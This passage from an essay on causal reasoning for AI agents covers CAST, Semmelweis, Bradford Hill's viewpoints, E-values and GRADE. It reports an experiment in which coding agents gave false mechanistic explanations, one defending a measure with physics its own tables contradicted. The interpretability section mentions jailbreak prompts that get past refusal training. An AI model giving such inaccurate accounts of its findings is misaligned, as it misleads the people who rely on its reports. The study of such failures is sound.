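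An agent should be able to write that a treatment "reduces" deaths if good trials support the claim, even if the mechanism is unknown. It should need separate evidence for any claim about how the treatment works. Plausibility, one of Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints, is most useful as a reason to recheck a surprising result.

### A mechanism without the benefit

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. If suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths, these patients should have benefited.

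Echt and colleagues published the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the risk of death, killing about one extra patient for every 21 treated.

The first step of the mechanism had experimental support, because doctors had given patients the drugs and seen the extra beats disappear. But the link between extra beats and death was only an association, which could arise if badly damaged hearts both produce extra beats and stop suddenly. The drugs can also provoke fatal rhythms themselves. Before CAST, an agent could have justifiably written that flecainide suppresses extra beats in these patients, but not that it prevents deaths.

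Russo and Williamson can easily accept the CAST result, though it is sometimes cited against mechanistic evidence in general. On their view, doctors needed evidence of a difference in deaths and did not have it. The trial counts against treating a mechanism as sufficient evidence of an effect. It counts more strongly against the idea that doctors must understand a mechanism before accepting an effect, because the excess of deaths was a good reason to stop prescribing the drugs whether or not anyone could explain it.

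### A benefit without an accepted mechanism

The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had the opposite problem. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one for training medical students and one for midwives. In the students' clinic, 459 of 4,010 mothers (11.4%) died in 1846, compared with 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) in the midwives' clinic. The hospital assigned women mainly by the day they arrived, so the two groups should have been similar.

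Students and doctors often came to the maternity ward straight from dissecting corpses, while midwives did no dissections. During an autopsy, a student's knife pricked the finger of one of Semmelweis's colleagues, who then died of an illness much like childbed fever. Semmelweis suspected that particles from corpses caused both illnesses. In May 1847 he had staff disinfect their hands with a chlorine solution. In 1848, 45 of 3,556 mothers died in the students' clinic and 43 of 3,219 in the midwives' clinic, about 1.3% in each.

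This was not a randomised trial, but the fall in deaths was large, came soon after the intervention, and removed the gap between two similar groups of patients. Many leading doctors still rejected the explanation, partly because it conflicted with their belief that the disease came from bad air and other general conditions. Russo and Williamson cite the case to support their thesis, since wide acceptance came only once germ theory supplied a mechanism. The thesis seems a fair description of how medicine behaved, but it would have been terrible advice, because the figures already justified disinfecting hands while doctors argued about why it worked.

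Having the wrong mechanism also led to deaths. Later in 1847, Semmelweis and his staff disinfected their hands, examined a woman with a festering cancer of the womb, and then examined twelve other women after washing only with soap. Eleven of the twelve died. Semmelweis had blamed matter from corpses, and the woman with cancer was alive, so his theory gave no reason to disinfect again after touching her. He then widened it to include decaying matter from living people. His data had established that disinfection worked after autopsies, but he needed the mechanism to know when else to disinfect.

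### Agents that find the right answer for the wrong reason

A mechanism is valuable to an agent for the same reason, because it predicts where a result will stop holding. Eulig tested whether coding agents get this right, using a simulated light detector buried in ice. Particles called muons and electrons both produce light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons could distinguish them. One measure that works is the fraction of photons that arrive within a short time W of the first one:

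$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving within } W \text{ of the first}}{\text{all photons in the event}}$$

When W is about one nanosecond, muons score higher than electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and sends out light at a sharp angle, so part of its light reaches the detector in a burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

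Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of four prompts. None of the five agents given an open-ended prompt chose this measure as its main one, while all five given the formula and the physics behind it did. These counts compare discovering a measure with using one that the prompt supplies. They don't measure how often agents gave false explanations, which happened in three of the five open-ended runs and in none of the runs with the formula.

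The three agents with false explanations made the same mistake. They saw that early light matters, but they measured it as the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents attributed the gap to a sharper burst from the electron's compact shower, but it arose because electron events contained far more photons, with a median of 114 against 14. A few late photons stretched the time range, so most of the others fell in its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. At 25 metres the agents' own measure gave 51% for both particles.

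More instructions helped some models and not others. One prompt gave the agents five steps to follow, including asking what could be wrong with their conclusions. Claude gave no false explanations in five runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave one in a single run. Another prompt contained a false claim that electrons have more early photons. All five Claude agents rejected it after looking at the data, but one then defended a different measure with physics that its own tables contradicted. Testing whether an agent rejects someone else's false claim can miss false claims that the agent makes itself.

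Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what happens under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then testing that prediction. This caught four of the seven false explanations across all the models. Recomputing the fixed-window measure caught the other three, but that works only when someone already knows a good measure. Eulig devised both checks after identifying the seven cases, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. A wrong mechanism can also pass the prediction check if it happens to predict correctly under the conditions tested. Still, the prediction check takes little effort, and a specification could require it before an agent writes "because".

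The experiment shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. It used one simulator and five runs per prompt, and one person, Eulig, judged all the explanations. Even if agents found the measure 40% of the time, all five runs would fail about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Newer models may do better.

### Mechanisms inside neural networks

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally, can change almost any part of the system and run it again, which doctors can't do with a patient. Even so, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that the field often describes evidence of association in the language of intervention or counterfactuals. Their main example is refusal, in which a language model declines to answer a harmful request. The evidence concerns the model's *activations*, the numbers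 it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

| Level in Pearl's hierarchy | Evidence | What a researcher may write | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
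| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safety training, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A network can contain confounders, just as a population can. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language and affect both the activations under study and, by a separate route, the model's refusal. The activations would predict refusal very well, but changing them would not affect it. Joshi and colleagues point to work in which a *probe* (a simple classifier trained on activations) identified a concept accurately, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe found did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

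Other methods have similar gaps. Researchers sometimes have a model describe what activates an internal feature. The description may correctly predict when the feature is active on new text even if the feature has no effect on the output. If removing a group of components, called a *circuit*, changes the behaviour, that is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the behaviour comes only from that circuit.

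Joshi and colleagues seem too quick to place some of these problems at the counterfactual level. A researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random choices, changing the activations in only one run, and see both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient. Whether a method has found the one true set of features inside a network is mostly a question of identification, meaning whether other sets could fit the evidence equally well. Their practical advice, which does not depend on this, is that researchers should state the exact quantity they are estimating, the kind of change they made, and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence.

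Some interpretability researchers now care less about explaining networks and judge their methods by measurable results. This is reasonable when the methods are used under conditions that match those of the test. Joshi and colleagues argue that predicting when success will carry over to new conditions requires causal assumptions, and Semmelweis used a mechanism to make the same kind of prediction.

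### Finding a pattern and showing what it does

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, that its model Claude had autonomously made a discovery in biology. CRISPR, which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, is a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

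*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the accompanying technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. In one family, from very large viruses that infect bacteria, Claude noticed that the enzyme's gene sat near a partner gene and a series of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. During infection, the virus makes a lot of RNA from these repeats, and the RNA appears as separate units. Yoon and colleagues take this to suggest that many different RNAs direct the enzyme.

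The repeats and their position are an observed pattern, and the RNA is a measured step, but the idea that the RNAs direct the enzyme is a hypothesis about a mechanism. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown the enzyme to be active and do not know what the system does for the virus. Biologists could purify the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA, or they could disable the enzyme or remove the repeats and see whether infection changes.

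Research on CRISPR itself went through these stages. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987. In 2005, three groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses and suggested that it might be part of an immune system. In 2007, Barrangou and colleagues established what this DNA did by showing that adding or removing pieces of it changed which viruses the bacteria could resist.

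In a widely shared post about Anthropic's announcement, the biologist Lucas Harrington similarly wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports this objection and the article's own view that narrowing a huge list of candidates is legitimate scientific work. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer whom Anthropic quoted, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

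Both views are compatible with the evidence. An agent could justifiably write that it had found a series of repeats beside a known type of enzyme, and that the virus makes RNA from the repeats. "Enzyme system" claims more, because it suggests that the enzyme works and that the parts work together. "Reminiscent of CRISPR" describes the layout accurately, but many readers will take it as a claim about function. The technical report is worded more carefully than the headline, so a specification that covered only an agent's papers would leave out the headline, which is what most people read.

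Yoon and colleagues also make a causal claim about Claude when they write that its recognition of the repeats is "attributable to" internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, the signals' response to repeats would be evidence only of association. Supporting the causal claim would require an intervention, such as suppressing the signals and seeing whether Claude stops noticing the repeats.

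A separate dispute concerns who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year without publishing them. The team had shared unpublished information with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used such information to train later models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier published work describing the system. The match between the two findings does not show whether Claude learned of the repeats from Mestre's team, because two groups searching similar DNA could easily notice the same repeats. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before the team first discussed the enzymes with Claude.

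## Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints and why they are not a checklist

Epidemiologists could not test whether smoking causes lung cancer the way biologists test what a gene does, by disabling it, so they had to decide from observational studies. Austin Bradford Hill had worked on that question for more than fifteen years when he set out his nine considerations in a 1965 lecture. Many researchers have since used them as a checklist, which he had warned against.

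### The dispute over smoking

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) linked the disease to smoking, and by 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General could cite 36 studies that found the association. Cigarette smokers were dying of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers.

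The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered randomised experiments, was not persuaded. In 1958 he suggested that people's genes might affect both whether they smoke and whether they get lung cancer. In his data on German twins, identical pairs had more similar smoking habits than non-identical pairs, so genes probably did influence smoking. His theory has the same structure as the supplement model in which exercise is a confounder, with genes in place of exercise.

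Heavy smokers got more lung cancer than light smokers, and people who quit got less than those who carried on. Both facts seemed to count against Fisher, but in *Cancer and Smoking* he called them "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". A gene that increased both the craving for cigarettes and the risk of cancer could produce them too.

Fisher's logic was sound, but he did little to find out whether his theory was true. The epidemiologist Paul Stolley, quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), complained that Fisher never organised a study to test it, and thought his resistance was partly due to his own smoking. Fisher also claimed that smokers who inhaled got less lung cancer than those who didn't. In The Spectator's *lung cancer and smoking* (1958), a reader who checked this claim could find only one relevant set of figures, from 1,400 patients,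 and inhaling seemed to make no difference.

### The nine viewpoints

*The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine aspects of an association to consider before deciding that causation is the most likely explanation. For each aspect, the table gives an example from Hill's lecture and a case where relying on that aspect would mislead. Most of these cases come from Hill or from *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005).

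| Viewpoint | Hill's example | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oil | Down syndrome is much more common among later-born children, but only because their mothers are older |
| Consistency: do different studies find it? | 29 studies that looked back from patients and 7 that followed people forward all linked smoking to lung cancer | Transfusions can cause HIV infection, but only if the blood contains the virus |
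| Specificity: is it limited to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had 16 deaths from lung cancer, against about 1 at national rates, but no excess of deaths outside the lung and nose | Infected milk caused scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid |
| Temporality: did the supposed cause come first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change what people eat | Never: a cause cannot follow its effect |
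| Biological gradient: does more exposure bring more disease? | Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24 and 2.27 for 25 or more | The drug DES, given to pregnant women, caused vaginal cancer in some daughters, but the risk did not climb with the dose |
| Plausibility: does biology suggest a mechanism? | Hill gave only counterexamples, such as the sweeps' cancer, which nobody in the 18th century could explain | A 19th-century essayist ridiculed the idea that ship passengers caught typhus from vermin, but lice do spread it |
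| Coherence: does it fit the known facts? | Lung cancer rose along with smoking, and smokers' airways showed abnormal tissue | Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but by 1965 nobody had managed to produce it in another animal |
| Experiment: does removing the exposure help? | A factory reduces its dust, or people stop smoking, and fewer fall ill | Draining swamps reduces malaria, as the false theory that swamp gas causes it predicts |
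| Analogy: do similar things have similar effects? | After thalidomide and rubella, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy | Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, left the American market over suspected birth defects that later research did not confirm |

Only temporality is logically necessary. Hill, however, wrote that none of the nine viewpoints "can be required as a sine qua non" (an indispensable condition), and he made no exception for temporality. Höfler (2005) says in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that Hill missed this point. A recent review, *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, misquotes Hill as exempting temporality. The exemption is logically correct, but Hill did not make it in his lecture. An agent that took the quotation from the review would repeat the error.

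The requirement that a cause precede its effect also applies case by case. If someone starts taking a supplement only after a heart attack, the supplement did not cause or prevent that attack, but it may still prevent attacks in people who took it earlier. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about causes and diseases in general.

Consistent results are weak evidence if every study has the same flaw. Hill described a study that asks patients in hospital for ulcer surgery about recent crises at home and compares them with patients in for a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off having his hernia repaired. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises have nothing to do with ulcers, and repeating the study will reproduce the error. Hill gave more weight to similar results from different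 kinds of study. An agent summarising the literature should not call studies inconsistent just because only some are statistically significant. As Rothman and Greenland point out, a large study and a small one can find the same effect and differ in significance.

Specificity is a poor general rule, since smoking causes many diseases, but it can help when a theory predicts that an exposure will *not* affect something. Höfler gives the epidemiologist Noel Weiss's example of helmets, which should protect riders' heads but not the rest of their bodies. If riders with helmets also have fewer injuries elsewhere, they are probably just more careful. Epidemiologists call the other injuries a *negative control*. In the supplement study, an agent could check whether takers also have fewer road accidents. If they do, they probably differ from non-takers in ways that could explain their healthier hearts.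 *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) recommends replacing specificity with negative controls, but warns that good ones are hard to find.

Shimonovich and colleagues also agree with Fisher on the biological gradient, because a confounder can easily produce one. For example, Down syndrome becomes more common with each later birth because mothers are older. A gradient still limits which confounders could explain the association, because any such confounder has to increase along with the exposure.

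### How strong a confounder would have to be

Hill argued that any other cause of the smokers' deaths would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should have been able to detect it. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had already made this argument precise in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless and smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer because of a gene. The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, even if nobody without it got lung cancer. This is impossible if more than one in nine non-smokers have the gene, because more than 100% of smokers would need it. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. These two conditions are known as the *Cornfield inequality*. Fisher's twin data were evidence that genes influence smoking, but not that any gene was nine times as common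 among smokers.

A gene that only just met both conditions would still fall short. Let a be how many times more common a confounder is in the exposed group, and b how many times it multiplies the risk. The largest risk ratio that the confounder can produce on its own is the *bounding factor*:

$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

With a and b both equal to 9, B is 81/17, or about 4.8. To explain a ratio of 9, a confounder with two equal ratios needs each of them to be about 17.5. This number is the *E-value*, which comes from setting a = b in the bounding factor and solving for the value that gives the observed risk ratio RR:

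$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For an exposure that seems protective, the analyst first inverts the risk ratio. People who didn't take the supplement had 5.2 / 2.8 = 1.86 times the risk of those who did, which gives an E-value of about 3.1. In the earlier table, 80% of non-takers didn't exercise, compared with 20% of takers, a ratio of 4. People who didn't exercise had 6% risk instead of 2%, a ratio of 3. The bounding factor is therefore (4 × 3) / (4 + 3 − 1) = 2, which is more than 1.86, so lack of exercise is enough to explain the whole association. An agent would be wrong to dismiss this confounder because one of its ratios is below 3.1, since the other is far enough above 3.1 to compensate.

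An E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it adds no evidence beyond that ratio. It also doesn't account for chance, measurement error or bias in who takes part in the study. Requiring a minimum E-value before an agent may write "causes" would be a bad rule, because it could reject true causal claims. Smoking causes heart disease, but smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers. That gives an E-value of 3.4, and Hill accepted that exercise or diet could more easily account for a difference of that size. A better rule would have the agent name the most likely confounders, estimate both ratios for each from the literature, and report whether the bounding factor is large enough to explain the association.

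### Why the viewpoints do not add up to a score

Hill did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for cause and effect, and he wrote that none of his viewpoints could settle the matter either way. He meant them to help people judge whether any other explanation of the facts was at least as likely as causation.

Researchers still score associations against the viewpoints. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* gives an association one point for each viewpoint it satisfies. A total of 1 to 3 means low confidence in causation, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 to 9 high. An agent could easily follow this rule, and anyone could check whether it had.

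The association between Down syndrome and birth order would earn four points, for strength, consistency, temporality and gradient. The association between nickel refining and cancer would also earn four. It was strong and specific, the work came before the cancer, and no man who joined after the refinery changed its processes in 1923 had developed cancer of the nose. Hill knew of no similar study elsewhere, and nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he readily accepted that the refinery had caused the cancers. Both associations would rate as "moderate", although the nickel association is causal and the birth order association disappears once researchers account for the mother's age.

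Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, object to this kind of scoring and summing. They argue that strength and gradient are only indirect hints about bias, and that epidemiologists can now estimate the likely size of each bias directly. They also recommend *triangulation*, or comparing studies whose methods have different weaknesses. They say a causal explanation gains support gradually, as rival explanations fail.

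Studies found more cancer of the womb lining among women taking oestrogen. Two researchers suggested that the treatment only caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who then found cancers that were already there. If so, the association should have been strongest among women who had just started treatment. Rothman and Greenland report that it was the same for short-term and long-term users, which ruled out earlier detection as the main explanation. The causal theory predicted that risk would rise with longer use, and the result did not show this either, so it counted more clearly against the rival explanation than in favour of causation. Scoring the evidence only on whether it showed a "gradient" would have missed most of this.

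Savitz and colleagues go further and hold that no algorithm can produce causal conclusions. If they are right, an agent can't determine which associations are causal just by following a specification, but the specification can still require it to list rival explanations, state what each one predicts, and check those predictions where the data allow. Anyone could check whether the agent did this, though judging whether it chose the right rival explanations would take expertise.

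Other epidemiologists prefer to translate the viewpoints into modern terms. *An evolved interpretation of Austin Bradford Hill's causal viewpoints* (Lesko and Fox, 2025) connects them to potential outcomes and causal diagrams. Shimonovich and colleagues do the same for each viewpoint in turn, and also compare the viewpoints with GRADE, which raises its certainty rating for large effects. They split consistency into whether an effect would carry over to a different population and whether the results of existing studies differ for no known reason. An effect can be real in one population and absent in another, so only unexplained differences count against causation. They find little use for coherence or analogy.

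*Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (Miao, 2025) turns specificity into a statistical test for studies with many exposures and many outcomes. In the simplest version, one hidden confounder affects all of them. It biases the estimated effect for each exposure-outcome pair in proportion to the confounder's link with the exposure and its effect on the outcome. This leaves a regular pattern across the pairs, and a real effect appears as a pair that breaks the pattern. The analyst has to assume upper limits on how many exposures affect the outcome and how many outcomes the exposures affect, but the limits can be loose. With ten exposures, for example, the analyst could assume only that at most eight affect the outcome.

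Neither the translators nor the critics want a score, but they disagree about how useful Hill's viewpoints still are. Höfler argues that seven of the nine depend on a theory of the whole causal system, and that in a complex system the decision whether to apply one comes close to a coin toss. An agent with the raw data should estimate the biases directly, but one reading a short published report may have only the size of the association and its gradient to work with. Phillips and Goodman (2004) wrote in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that they knew of no study that had tested whether conclusions based on causal criteria hold up better than others.

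### Asserting and acting

Phillips and Goodman think the most important part of the lecture is its neglected last page, where Hill discusses when to act. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel at home they dislike, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

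A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Let p be the probability that the association is causal, G the gain from acting if it is, and L the loss from acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose replacing the oil would gain 9 units of benefit if the oil causes cancer and lose 1 if it doesn't. The factory should replace the oil if the probability that it causes cancer is above 10%. For a household fuel ban that would gain 1 unit if the fuel is harmful and lose 3 if it isn't, the threshold is 75%. Waiting for more evidence is also a choice, and people may keep falling ill in the meantime.

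Estimating the losses is often the hard part. Hill thought that wrongly restricting a morning-sickness drug would do "no great harm". Phillips and Goodman object that he dismissed what women might want. Bendectin's history supports their objection, since its withdrawal left many pregnant women without an effective treatment for nausea.

A specification therefore needs separate thresholds for asserting causation and for acting on the evidence. Hill wrote that on scientific grounds the judgement about causation should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". Höfler blurs this distinction by writing that the evidence required for a causal effect should depend on the consequences of acting on it. An agent's conclusions can reach a factory owner, a regulator and a patient, who have different things to lose. If the agent wrote "causes" more readily when action was cheap, none of them could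 tell how strong the evidence was. The agent could instead write of the oil: "The evidence does not establish that this oil causes cancer, but there is a substantial chance that it does, and replacing it would cost little." This gives the factory owner a reason to act without overstating the evidence.

### Language models and the viewpoints

*An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox, 2023) describes a tool that uses a language model to review epidemiology papers. Cox tested it on a study of 68.5 million Americans which concluded that tighter limits on fine-particle air pollution would save 143,257 lives in a decade. After a conversation about study design and Hill's viewpoints, ChatGPT-4 called the evidence for causation strong and said that "multiple Bradford Hill criteria are satisfied". When Cox asked how to improve particular sections, it pointed out that there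 might be errors in measuring exposure and missing confounders.

Cox's assistant automates this closer questioning. A script has the model review the study design first, then the analysis, the results and the discussion, and finally the abstract, so that its advice on the paper's claims draws on the problems it has found. The approach is sensible, but a model asked for improvements will suggest some for any paper, even a sound one. The reviews would be useful only if they were harsher on weak papers than on strong ones. Cox began a pilot study with authors and reviewers at a journal, but too few people took part.

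Cox reports in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"* that the project belongs to a research programme of the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association. Chemical companies often benefit when regulators demand more proof of harm. This doesn't make the assistant's criticisms wrong, but anyone testing it should check that it holds studies that find a chemical safe to the same standard as those that find harm.

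Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, tested four models on 11 estimates from four published studies. They name no funder, and thank a journal whose call for papers prompted the work. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. The formula printed in the paper is wrong for ratios below 1, because it uses |RR − 1| and omits the step of inverting those ratios first. For the supplement's ratio of 0.54 it gives 1.04 instead of 3.1, which would wrongly suggest that almost any confounder could explain the association.

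The models agreed less about how to interpret the numbers. Xiang and colleagues asked them how likely unmeasured confounding was to explain each association, with "unlikely", "possibly" and "highly likely" as the options. DeepSeek answered "possibly" for all 11 associations, while the other three models agreed with one another on 8. For the association between smoking and a lung-scarring disease, which had an E-value of 3.7, ChatGPT and Claude chose "unlikely" and Gemini chose "possibly". ChatGPT also gave different answers for two estimates with E-values of about 1.32.

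All four models suggested reasonable confounders, such as workplace dust for the lung disease, but they were not prompted to say how strong those confounders were. Xiang and colleagues judged the verdicts mainly by whether they matched the size of the E-value, so a model could do well just by answering "unlikely" when the E-value was large and "highly likely" when it was small.

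## GRADE: rating certainty and choosing the verb

Hill refused to set rules for drawing conclusions from evidence, but reviewers and guideline writers have to publish conclusions, and by 2000 they had several competing systems for grading them. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) began that year as an informal collaboration to reduce the confusion. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it. It is the only one of the three schemes that prescribes a sentence for stating the conclusion.

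### How a rating works

Reviewers rate a *body of evidence*, meaning all the studies they have found on how one treatment affects one outcome, so the same treatment can receive several ratings. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins is rated as high certainty, the evidence on clots near the skin as moderate, and the evidence on swelling as low.

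The rating shows how sure the reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. The threshold might be no effect, or the smallest benefit that patients would care about.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Most of the examples below come from Schünemann and colleagues or from *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

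| Reason | What reviewers ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Down: risk of bias | Could the studies' design or conduct have distorted the results? | Trials of probiotics in children lost track of many participants |
| Down: inconsistency | Do the studies disagree for no known reason? | The same trials varied widely on how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea |
| Down: indirectness | Do the people, treatments and outcomes match the question? | The stocking trials used a swelling scale that nobody had validated |
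| Down: imprecision | Does the confidence interval include importantly different answers? | The risk ratio for clots near the skin was 0.45, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.13 |
| Down: publication bias | Are unfavourable studies missing? | Of 74 antidepressant trials, companies published 37 of the 38 with positive results but left 22 of the other 36 unpublished |
| Up: large effect | Is the effect too big for confounding to explain easily? | Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death |
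| Up: dose-response gradient | Does more treatment bring more effect? | Each extra unit of radiation after prostate surgery went with 2% more relapse-free survival |
| Up: opposing bias | Would the likely biases have hidden the effect? | Doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients, who still did better (invented) |

The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. In Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), "very low" means that the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate.

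Core GRADE is a simplified version of GRADE published in The BMJ in 2025. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that the official guidance had spread across 20 years of papers and become badly organised and partly out of date. Core GRADE keeps large effects and gradients as reasons to raise a rating. Reviewers now consider the direction of bias earlier, when deciding whether to lower the rating at all. Core GRADE also gives numbers for several decisions, which makes it more useful for an agent.

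### Trials, cohorts and cigarettes

Suppose five trials together give 10,000 people the supplement and 10,000 a placebo. In the supplement group, 320 people have heart attacks, compared with 400 in the placebo group. The risk ratio is 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.92), which means 8 fewer people with heart attacks per 1,000 (3 to 12 fewer). The certainty rating starts at high.

- **Risk of bias:** In three trials, staff could see which group the next volunteer would join, so they could have steered healthier people towards the supplement. These trials carry 70% of the weight in the combined result. Guyatt and colleagues suggest lowering the rating when flawed studies dominate, and offer two possible cut-offs, 55% or more and over 65%. The trials pass both, so the rating falls to moderate.
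- **Inconsistency:** All five trials find similar effects.
- **Indirectness:** The volunteers resemble the people who would receive the supplement.
- **Imprecision:** The whole interval lies below 1, so the data are precise enough to show some benefit.
- **Publication bias:** Trial registries list no missing studies.

The evidence is of moderate certainty, and the agent may write that the supplement "probably reduces" heart attacks.

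Two choices could have changed that verb. If the reviewers had asked whether the supplement prevents at least 5 heart attacks per 1,000 people, the interval of 3 to 12 would have included values on both sides of 5, and the rating would have dropped again for imprecision, to low. If the flawed trials had carried 60% of the weight, reviewers using the lower cut-off would still have marked the evidence down. Those using the higher one would have compared the flawed trials with the sound ones. If the two sets agreed, the reviewers would have used them all and kept the rating at high. If they disagreed, the reviewers would have relied on the sound trials alone, as reviewers of steroids for pneumonia did when the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 4.4 days in the flawed trials and 1.0 in the sound ones.

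Now suppose there are no trials, only four cohort studies with the same counts as the original supplement study. They cover 40,000 people and give a risk ratio of 0.54, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.60. The rating starts at low. None of the studies recorded exercise, an obvious possible confounder, so the rating falls to very low. The other four reasons for lowering it don't apply. Core GRADE lets reviewers consider raising a rating for a large effect when the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, but 0.54 misses the cut-off. Even a ratio of 0.4 would not have helped, because reviewers may not raise a rating they have already lowered for bias. The evidence from the cohorts is therefore rated two levels lower than the evidence from the trials, even though the cohorts have twice as many people and a larger apparent effect.

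If the cohort studies had adjusted for exercise, they might have found a risk ratio of 1, and the agent would write that the supplement "may result in little to no difference". That would be wrong if the supplement works by getting people to exercise. GRADE requires reviewers to ask whether studies adjusted adequately for confounders, but reviewers need something like Pearl's causal diagrams to decide which variables are confounders.

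The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer shows how observational studies can earn a high rating. They start at low, but if reviewers find no serious problems with them, a large effect can raise the rating. Smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers, and a ratio above 5 can raise the rating by two levels, to high. Among doctors, lung cancer deaths also rose with the amount smoked, which supports the same conclusion but can't raise the rating further because high is the maximum. An agent can then write that smoking "results in a large increase in" lung cancer, without adding "may", even though there was no randomised trial.

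Guyatt and colleagues justify these cut-offs with modelling studies, which found that confounding alone is unlikely to produce such ratios. Ratios of 2 and 5 correspond to E-values of about 3.4 and 9.5, so the cut-offs turn Cornfield's reply to Fisher into a standard rule.

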